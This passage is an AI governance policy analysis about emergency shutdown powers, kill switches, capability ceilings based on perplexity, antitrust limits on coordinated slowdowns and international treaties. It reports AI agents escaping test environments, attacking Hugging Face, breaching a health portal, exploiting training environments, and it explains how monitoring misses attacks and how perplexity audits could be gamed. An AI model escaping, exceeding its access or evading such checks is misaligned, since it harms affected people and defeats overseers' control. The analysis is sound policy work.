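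Without issuing an order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the government's first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI complied and linked the limits to a 2 June executive order telling agencies to build a framework for vetting models, according to Fortune (2026), but the framework did not exist yet. When the limits ended in July, a White House official denied having given OpenAI clearance, saying it needed none, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a company that receives only a request has no decision to appeal.

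The limits, which the government kept in place for about two weeks, also applied only to customers and not to OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the week that OpenAI released the model to the public, agents running on it in the company's internal tests joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

After the order against Anthropic, LawAI urged Congress to replace such measures with a statute. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would do this for emergencies. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary for AI security but would not need that official's agreement. An order could cover everything or only certain users, purposes or means of access,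 and it would go through these stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The secretary makes a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to ask for one, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The developer sees the evidence, and the government must show that it is adequate.
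3. **Final order.** The secretary sets out the facts and reasons in writing. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
4. **Court review.** The federal district court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

The secretary would have to lift an order once the risk was no longer imminent, and send every order to Congress within three days. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. For a company with revenue of $60 billion a year, or about $164 million a day, that might be cheaper than obeying. The stronger deterrent is the prison term of up to ten years for wilful violations.

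The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk needs work. It requires the risk to be "present or impending", which could mean that a disaster is about to happen, or only that a risk of disaster exists today, even if the disaster is years away. A court would probably prefer the narrower meaning because the section deals with emergencies, but the secretary would apply the definition first.

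Under the bill, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The secretary could therefore suspend a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it in court on any other grounds. Fable's 18-day shutdown would fit within that period. The bill does bar a second provisional order on the same facts. The hearing also gives the developer some protection, though the secretary or an officer the secretary chooses would conduct it.

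To prevent another improvised shutdown, Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration that gave espionage or export control as its reason could argue that Section 8 did not apply, and a judge would have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

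### The Commission's powers and Anthropic's draft

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission's new enforcement powers include restricting access to models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the model. Although these are formally requests, a large provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For the company with $60 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.8 billion, equal to 180 days of fines under Section 8.

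As worded, Article 93 oddly lets the Commission ask for a recall whenever this is "necessary and appropriate", but lets it ask for safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". EU law's general requirement of proportionality should stop the Commission from using the harsher measure on weaker evidence. The article sets no timetable for emergencies, and because it concerns supply to the market, it is unclear whether it covers a company's internal use of a model.

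Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The draft bill would limit that authority to imminent threats of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

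| Power | Who decides | What they must show | When a court can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Nothing specific to AI | If somebody sues |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | Secretary of commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | If the provider challenges it |
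| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Imminent harm of catastrophic size | Before any order |

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. This may matter less than it seems, because a judge who has found that a catastrophe is imminent has already considered that harm. Calvin's more serious objection is that the draft would also stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, which could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The promised revision of the wording on state law may fix this. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, added in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the draft leaves out some of what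 the company would like to see in law.

### Where an order would not reach

Section 8 covers a dangerous model that the developer uses internally to write most of its code and monitor its other models. Shutting that model down completely could disable the monitoring and leave engineers without the tool they need to find the fault. The June order would also have locked out some of Anthropic's own researchers. A better order would cut the model's access to the internet and to training code but let a small team keep using it under supervision. Officials would still struggle to check that the company had obeyed, because nobody outside the company can see what runs on its servers.

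An order against internal use could also cover more models than the secretary intends. Unless it specified otherwise, it would apply to any later model trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs. A company that uses one model to write training data for the next could have to stop using both.

If the developer has published the weights, an order comes too late for copies people have already downloaded. Section 8 binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not unconnected people who downloaded the model. The order could remove the official download page, and a European recall could do little more. Regulators worried about an open model therefore have to act before it is published, when the evidence is weakest.

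A model that has copied itself to rented servers poses a similar problem. Ordering its developer to stop it achieves nothing if the developer cannot find it. The company renting out the servers could switch them off, but if it does not know what it is hosting, it is not acting together with the developer, so Section 8 would not bind it. Police would need a warrant or the host's cooperation. Section 8 would probably not prevent them from acting, since it limits only restrictions on a developer's own activities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were easier to stop because they ran on OpenAI's servers. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) complains that the models roamed the internet for four days, but that was because OpenAI, which could have switched them off at any time, had not noticed them.

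A false alarm would do the most damage if the model were widely used. Anthropic stated that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model the government made it recall. They could still use its older models, which limited the disruption, but a hospital that had tested its software with only one model could not safely switch to another immediately. Section 8 lets the secretary restrict only the dangerous use, for example by blocking requests to find software flaws, but it offers no compensation for a mistake.

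### How much evidence should be enough

Leaving aside the risk of abuse, an order is worth its cost if:

probability that it prevents a catastrophe × harm > cost of the order

Suppose suspending a popular model costs its users and developer $100 million a day, and the catastrophe it might prevent would cost $1 trillion. A one-day suspension is worthwhile if it has at least a 0.01% chance of preventing the catastrophe. A 45-day suspension costs $4.5 billion, so it needs at least a 0.45% chance. If the catastrophe would injure nobody and barely reach the bill's $1 billion damage threshold, a 45-day suspension would cost more than the catastrophe. The evidence required should therefore depend on the length of the order and the size of the harm, but Section 8 applies one harm threshold in all cases.

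A high rate of mistaken orders, which critics of a low bar would point to, does not by itself show that the bar is too low. In an invented example, one alarming report in 1,000 comes before a real catastrophe, and officials act on 90% of the real warnings and mistakenly on 5% of the others. About 98% of their orders would be mistakes. But if the other 2% each prevented a $1 trillion loss, the orders as a whole would still be worth about four times what they cost, even if each lasted 45 days. This calculation leaves out the effect of a long run of false alarms, which would lead companies and the public to distrust the next order.

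The risk of abuse is a better argument for a high bar. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities in June, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted. A court has since struck down the blacklisting, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). This does not prove that the June order was a punishment. But an official who can shut down a company's main product for weeks has great power over that company even without using it, as OpenAI's compliance with a mere request suggests.

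The executive branch can also abuse such a power by not using it. Section 8 does not require the secretary to act, even after one of the bill's licensed verifiers reports an imminent catastrophic risk. Verifiers must report such a risk within 72 hours of finding it. Under Anthropic's draft, a court could not intervene unless Commerce applied to it. Congress could require the secretary to answer every such report in writing and send a copy to congressional committees, which would make favouritism towards a company harder to hide.

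Courts can act quickly. American federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes after hearing only one side, and these orders normally last up to 14 days. A sensible compromise would let the secretary act alone to stop a model for a few days on modest evidence, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. This would be quicker than Anthropic's draft and would remove most of the 45-day period that Section 8 exempts from review. The judge would need technical help and should give some weight to evaluators who have tested the model.

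### Preparing to carry out an order

An order achieves little if the company has no quick way to carry it out. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported in July on a bill to address this, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced after the Hugging Face attack. According to CyberScoop, it would let the federal cybersecurity agency require frontier developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The same opinion piece opposes the idea as a danger to critical infrastructure. An intruder who gained control of such a switch could cut off every power company and hospital that used the model, so the government should not be able to operate it remotely. Instead, two of the developer's employees could operate it together after confirming that the order was genuine.

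Somebody also has to notice that a shutdown is needed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 some of the time, and 20 never. Running it more often would help with the 12, but probably not with the 20. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that cuts agents off from the resources they need. This could work inside a customer's own network, but not against an agent that has found resources elsewhere.

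Speed matters most when the loss of control is one that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* classes as recoverable. Each developer, each large cloud company and the Commerce Department would need a named person on duty at all hours. The cloud companies might have to search for an escaped copy of a model. OpenAI might have traced the July attack to its own agents sooner if its security team had had a direct line to Hugging Face's and an agreed way to compare server records.

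Section 8 requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has already published methods for conducting one. A secretary who never publishes methods therefore never has to produce an assessment, so Congress should set a deadline for publishing them. Once they are published, department officials could rehearse a decision on a hypothetical incident and learn which evidence they would need to request in the first hour.

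Developers could rehearse a shutdown by switching off a model in one region and timing how long it takes for every copy to stop. The drill would also show which customers have no substitute, and whether engineers can save the agents' messages and the model's written reasoning before the servers shut down. The shutdown controls should run on separate systems that the model cannot alter, which requires care at a company where the model writes much of the code.

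## Limits on what AI may be built to do

Audits, licences and emergency orders all require someone to judge how dangerous a particular model is. Legislators can avoid some of these judgements by fixing a limit in advance. A *red line* forbids a behaviour or use whatever its benefits, such as giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons. A *ban* or *pause* on development stops companies from building a certain kind of system, permanently or until some condition is met. A *moving ceiling* lets companies build models up to a stated level of capability, and rises as safeguards improve. Someone still has to weigh the risks when setting the limit and whenever a ceiling rises, but between those decisions a company cannot gain an exemption by arguing that its model is safe.

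### Red lines

In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 public figures signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers' examples of red lines included AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, systems that copy themselves and systems that people cannot shut down. The call left governments to choose the red lines, which made it easier to sign but postponed the hardest decision. By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement.

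The call asks for "clear and verifiable" red lines. "No self-replication" can be fairly clear if the rule is narrow. Developers routinely copy their models to serve more customers, so the rule should forbid only unauthorised copying, such as a model moving its own weights to an outside machine and running there. Such a transfer leaves evidence in the developer's outgoing traffic. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills a terabyte and takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A developer that monitors this traffic could notice the transfer, but a regulator would depend on the developer's records.

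An agent can also multiply without moving any weights. It could open new accounts with its own developer's service, start more agents there and pass them its notes, which might take up only a few kilobytes. The rule would have to specify whether it covers this. If the rule forbids the act, the regulator finds out only after the escape. If it forbids the ability, somebody has to decide whether a model that escapes in 14 of 100 instructed attempts violates the rule, which is the kind of judgement about risk that a red line was meant to avoid.

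The rule "No system that cannot be shut down" is harder to check. A regulator can order a drill, but a successful drill shows only that the developer could stop the model that day, under those conditions. Read literally, the rule would also ban all open-weight models, including small ones that run on a phone and that few people consider dangerous, because nobody can switch off every copy of a model once its weights are published. A regulator could more easily enforce a narrower duty, such as stopping every copy on the developer's own servers within 15 minutes in an unannounced drill. This duty would be useful, but it would not cover a copy that had already escaped.

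### The argument for halting work on superintelligence

Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence goes further, because it would forbid a kind of system before anyone knew how it behaved. The usual argument for such a halt has six premises:

1. If companies carry on as they are, one of them will eventually build a superintelligence.
2. Nobody can reliably determine what such a system will aim at.
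3. If its aims conflicted with people's, they could not correct or stop it, and everyone might die or permanently lose power.
4. Researchers will not learn how to control it in time unless development slows.
5. The expected harm of continuing outweighs the benefit of having superintelligence sooner.
6. Governments can enforce a halt well enough for it to reduce the danger.

The first premise has become easier to accept. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But such results also make a ban harder to write, because a system can far exceed people at mathematics and still fail at ordinary tasks. The law would have to specify which abilities, and how many, make a system superintelligent.

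The second premise describes present methods fairly well. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers automatically, so when a model behaves badly, engineers have no faulty line of code to correct. Critics reply that most models follow most instructions and that the methods are improving. The argument may not need this premise. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI has written that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The third premise can also be disputed, since monitoring or other AI systems might restrain a system that no person could outwit.

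The main dispute over the fourth premise is about safety research. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's plan for its next phase, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect researchers to need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on alignment. If so, a halt could delay the research it was supposed to make time for. Supporters of a halt can answer that existing models would remain available, and that researchers still understand these poorly. A halt would still prevent researchers from studying failures that appear only in more capable models.

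Two objections to the fifth premise are that nobody knows the probability of disaster and that a halt would sacrifice large benefits. Suppose a ten-year halt would cost 100 million lives that superintelligent medicine would have saved, while extinction would kill eight billion people. Counting only people now alive, the halt saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than:

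100 million ÷ 8 billion = 1.25 percentage points

Whether to support a halt depends less on the size of the risk than on how far the halt would reduce it. Someone who puts the risk at 3% could support a halt that would halve it, while someone who puts it at 20% should oppose one that would only move the work to a less careful developer.

Much therefore depends on the sixth premise. As training gets more efficient, a secret project needs fewer chips, which is why one draft treaty banning superintelligence would restrict some research as well as large training runs. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it later in a worse position. That could happen if a government stopped its own companies while others carried on. The objection is much weaker against a halt that all the leading developers observe until researchers have met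 a stated condition. Leicht finds *pacing*, or choosing how fast development proceeds, more promising than a pause, but complains that nobody has settled what it means in practice.

### A ceiling that can rise

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

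As Constantin (2026) describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the test for the first threshold would be people's continued ability to monitor the models. The proposal does not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared because careful companies otherwise fall behind. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

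Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". This criticism is fair as long as the plan sets no numerical ceiling and appoints nobody to decide when to raise it. A ceiling that can rise is still a limit if it stays in place until someone independent confirms that the safeguards work, but not if developers can raise it whenever it gets in their way.

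### Perplexity, the proposed yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had put forward in *Perplexity and Intelligence* eight days earlier. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is, after pretraining, when it predicts each token of a text it has not seen before. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next:

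log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The log-perplexity, which researchers also call *pretraining loss*, is ln 256 ÷ 4, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a ceiling on capability means a minimum perplexity.

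overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's log-perplexity figures. The last two columns convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
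| Level near which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer at 0.76 would take almost three years to reach a limit of 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent rate.

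A developer can measure perplexity, a single number, before a model has learned to use tools or carry out long tasks, but it does not show which abilities the model will have. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Anyone who set a limit of 0.70 would therefore be guessing which capabilities a model past that limit would have.

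Companies also cut text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Suppose one model scores 0.8 per token with tokens four characters long, and another scores 0.9 with tokens five characters long. Per character, their scores are 0.20 and 0.18, so the second model is the better predictor even though its published score is worse. A regulator could correct for this by testing every model on the same text and dividing each model's total score by the number of characters in the text.

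### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises them.

First, loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. A ceiling based on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's argument. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A ceiling just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed most of that progress.

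In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a ceiling. In 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on a general index of capability rose by 6.9 points a year at constant perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A ceiling might therefore slow progress by half at most. The effect could well be smaller, because the companies that built these models could also work on pretraining, whereas companies under a ceiling would put all their effort into the methods it still allowed.

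Second, a developer can easily worsen its model's score without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that immediately, but a developer could instead train its model to give one correct token in every thousand a probability of e^−100. This would add about 0.1 to the log-perplexity, so a model that should score 0.68 would score 0.78 and pass a required minimum of 0.70. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a suspicious model to bring out any hidden ability.

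Third, a limit that covers only pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI similarly found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. This is the most serious of the three objections because the limit could make the models that companies build more dangerous.

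Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the ceiling held, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A company could then use all of these methods at once if the ceiling rose or if it broke the ceiling. Thieves could steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, because the delay would still provide more time and a first standard could be improved later. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the search for better methods.

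Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A ceiling that used all of these measures would be harder to evade. But perplexity is attractive because it avoids disputes over evidence, and the additional tests would bring those disputes back.

### AI that does AI research

Both companies single out AI research because it could make every other limit fail faster. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, without human direction. If the first new generation took 12 months and each generation doubled the speed of research, the next two would take six and three months, and all later generations would arrive within two years of the start. Research would probably slow down at some point, because experiments need chips and time, but a regulator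 that reviewed its rules every two years might still miss the whole sequence. A misaligned model could also pass its faults on to its successors, and all of this could happen during internal use.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in September that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that the company should not pursue it until it could be done safely. Three months earlier, Altman and Pachocki had made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals and expected AI to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. These positions are compatible only if someone can distinguish supervised from unsupervised research.

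Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

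A rough calculation shows why a legislature might want this figure. If AI did a share *f* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go faster by a factor of at most:

1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

When the share is 26%, the factor is 1.35; at 90% it is 10, and at 99% it is 100. The last few percentage points matter far more than the first 26, so a law that used the share as a trigger would have to take effect well before the share reached 90%. But there is no agreed way to measure it. If an engineer approves a hundred experiments that a model designed, the company could credit the work to either the engineer or the model.

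The other two measures are needed for the same reason. A high share with close oversight is less worrying than a lower share when nobody reads what the agents do. Figures on computing power would show whether a company that promised to slow down had moved its chips from developing new models to serving customers or studying safety. But full disclosure would help rivals. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted evidence about its AI research to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies could give the details to a regulator or resident evaluators and publish only the totals.

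Landymore reports that Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, a limit that does not depend on measuring the share. If new models arrive every three months, the wait lengthens each cycle by about 15%. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the wait would double its length. The wait therefore slows development more as progress speeds up, which is when it would be most useful. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a "speed limit" against full self-improvement among the principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out on 30 November. A company's own waiting period is easier to abandon than a law, particularly when a rival is ahead.

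### Competition law

If companies agree on a slowdown instead, they may break the law. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements among competitors to restrict output are particularly suspect. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs regard the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement to do so.

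The suit faces two obstacles. Similar public statements alone do not prove an agreement, and American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to regulate them. A signed commitment to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 would give plaintiffs a much better case.

An agreement between AI companies to slow development might be illegal even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. EU law also forbids competitors from agreeing to limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, AI companies would be trying to offer more protection, and EU law can exempt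 an agreement whose benefits reach consumers. But a slowdown could also benefit the market leaders commercially, since they would spend less on research and new rivals would find it harder to overtake them.

A company may slow down alone, as Anthropic has with its waiting period. Kaplan similarly describes Pachocki's plan as a set of limits that laboratories could adopt "individually". That wording would give the laboratories little protection if they had first discussed what number to set, or if each promised to stop only if the others did, because a court could infer an agreement. Lehane proposes that the laboratories build shared standards "with or without government support", including for when to slow or stop, which carries the same risk.

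Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may share test methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour. It would protect them much less if they agreed on a ceiling, because private plaintiffs can sue regardless of what regulators advise. If Congress set the ceiling by law, companies could comply without making an agreement with their rivals. Congress could also let officials approve a specific agreement and attend the meetings, much as the government did under the Defense Production Act when medical suppliers coordinated during the Covid-19 pandemic.

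## Forms of international agreement on advanced AI

A ceiling set by Congress would bind American companies but not their rivals abroad. People in other countries would also bear part of the risk if the ceiling failed. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal, although Australia had no say in how the company contained its models.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and finds three common reasons for preferring international rules: the harm crosses borders, competing states may neglect safety, and checking compliance requires cooperation because the AI chip supply chain spans several countries. A company facing a strict law could also train its models in a country without one, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls a "compute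 haven". A model's weights can cross a border even more easily.

The main objection to an international agreement is that a few states host nearly all frontier development, so their own laws might be enough. Belfield expected that regulators would need to watch only the world's five to ten biggest companies. If the United States and China each passed a good law, most other countries could do without a treaty.

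A country can require incident reports and audits on its own, because they take companies little time. A law that slows development achieves less if only one country adopts it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, a law that held American companies back for two years would delay the world's most capable models by only about six months. If China paused too, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A small group of states could therefore achieve most of the delay at first, but each has a reason to wait for the others to act.

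### Shared standards and incident exchange

The lightest agreements would require states to use common tests and warn other governments of danger. Safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, already do some of this voluntarily. For example, the British and American institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Belfield argues that once institutes agree on the best way to test for a danger and their governments require it, they have in effect created an international standard. Scholefield and colleagues note that the institutes would also have to accept one another's results, because some tests require a security clearance that foreign evaluators may not get.

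An incident exchange would go further than current law. SB 53 lets California share developers' reports with the federal government but does not provide for sharing them with foreign governments. With an exchange in place, Australia could have expected the US government to tell it about the health portal, provided that OpenAI had reported the incident to the US government.

International agreements on advanced AI usually carry no penalty for breaking them. One exception is a proposed International AI Organisation, which would certify countries instead of companies. To stay certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

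A *framework convention* is a treaty in which governments first agree on aims and procedures and add specific duties later, in protocols, as they did for climate change. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thinks it is too late to ask for a pause but wants institutions that can set safeguards and standards. Governments may find such a convention easy to sign because it demands little at first, but for the same reason they may never negotiate the protocols. Two legal scholars cited by Scholefield and colleagues propose listing the protocols in the convention, with a timetable for negotiating each.

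### An inspection agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the same tasks as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for civilian nuclear programmes, inspects them and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. A member state would have to regulate its frontier developers to an agreed standard and let the agency check the result. The scheme would build on national laws that apply above a compute threshold, which Belfield put at about 10^26 operations.

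The agency would start with unintrusive checks, such as comparing what companies promised in their safety policies with what they did. It might later monitor chips remotely, and eventually send inspectors to the largest data centres to check randomly chosen chips for tampering. The IAEA grew in a similar way. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and governments settled its model inspection agreement about thirteen years after its founding in 1957.

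Belfield would like all the main AI powers in one forum but thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because of general hostility, China's objections to US chip controls and fears of Chinese espionage. Such an agency could still stop allies from undercutting one another, but it could not reassure states that distrust each other, which is what the IAEA is best known for.

### A bargain over chips

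An agency that only inspects cannot make a state comply. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gives states an incentive to do so. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises the treaty's central bargain, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers commit to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with states that comply with IAEA safeguards.

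Belfield's equivalent is a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the International AI Agency had found compliant. If a country broke the rules, deliveries would stop until it complied again. A stockpile would not protect it for long, since new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The first step would be a registry of advanced chips, which could start with reports from only six companies.

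The threat works only while a country must import its chips. Belfield judged in 2024 that independent supply chains were years if not decades away, but conceded that export controls encourage countries to build their own supply chains, smuggle chips and find methods that need fewer chips.

The proposal also copies only part of the NPT's bargain. Members would accept safeguards on their own AI industries. This is fairer than the NPT, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. The leading AI powers would offer access to chips and a share of AI's benefits, but they would promise nothing comparable to disarmament.

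### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which companies could keep developing frontier models unless evaluators found the risk unacceptable. Each member state would have to:

- have safety institutes or other public bodies test models above a compute threshold at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings;
- require audits of the developers' security and risk management;
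- make cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing power they use;
- pause a model's development if the institutes judge the risk unacceptable.

The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and would need both the United States and China as members. Safety institutes would choose the compute threshold. This postpones a difficult dispute, because the proposals in the review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some of those proposals would let an international laboratory train models that nobody else may train, an exemption that Scholefield and colleagues reject.

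The proposal suggests that an international body might carry out inspections, but it leaves each government to stop its own companies, which is the treaty's weak point. It does not specify whose judgement would prevail if the British institute judged an American model too dangerous and the American institute disagreed, or what other members could do if the United States let the training continue.

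### An allied development partnership

Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models together, in partnership with the leading companies. Allies would contribute money, chips, skilled people and energy. The United States would make the main decisions, and allies could object or leave. The partnership would be based on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get limited access. Belfield rejects the more popular comparison with CERN, the European physics laboratory, because frontier AI has much greater military value and is more attractive to spies.

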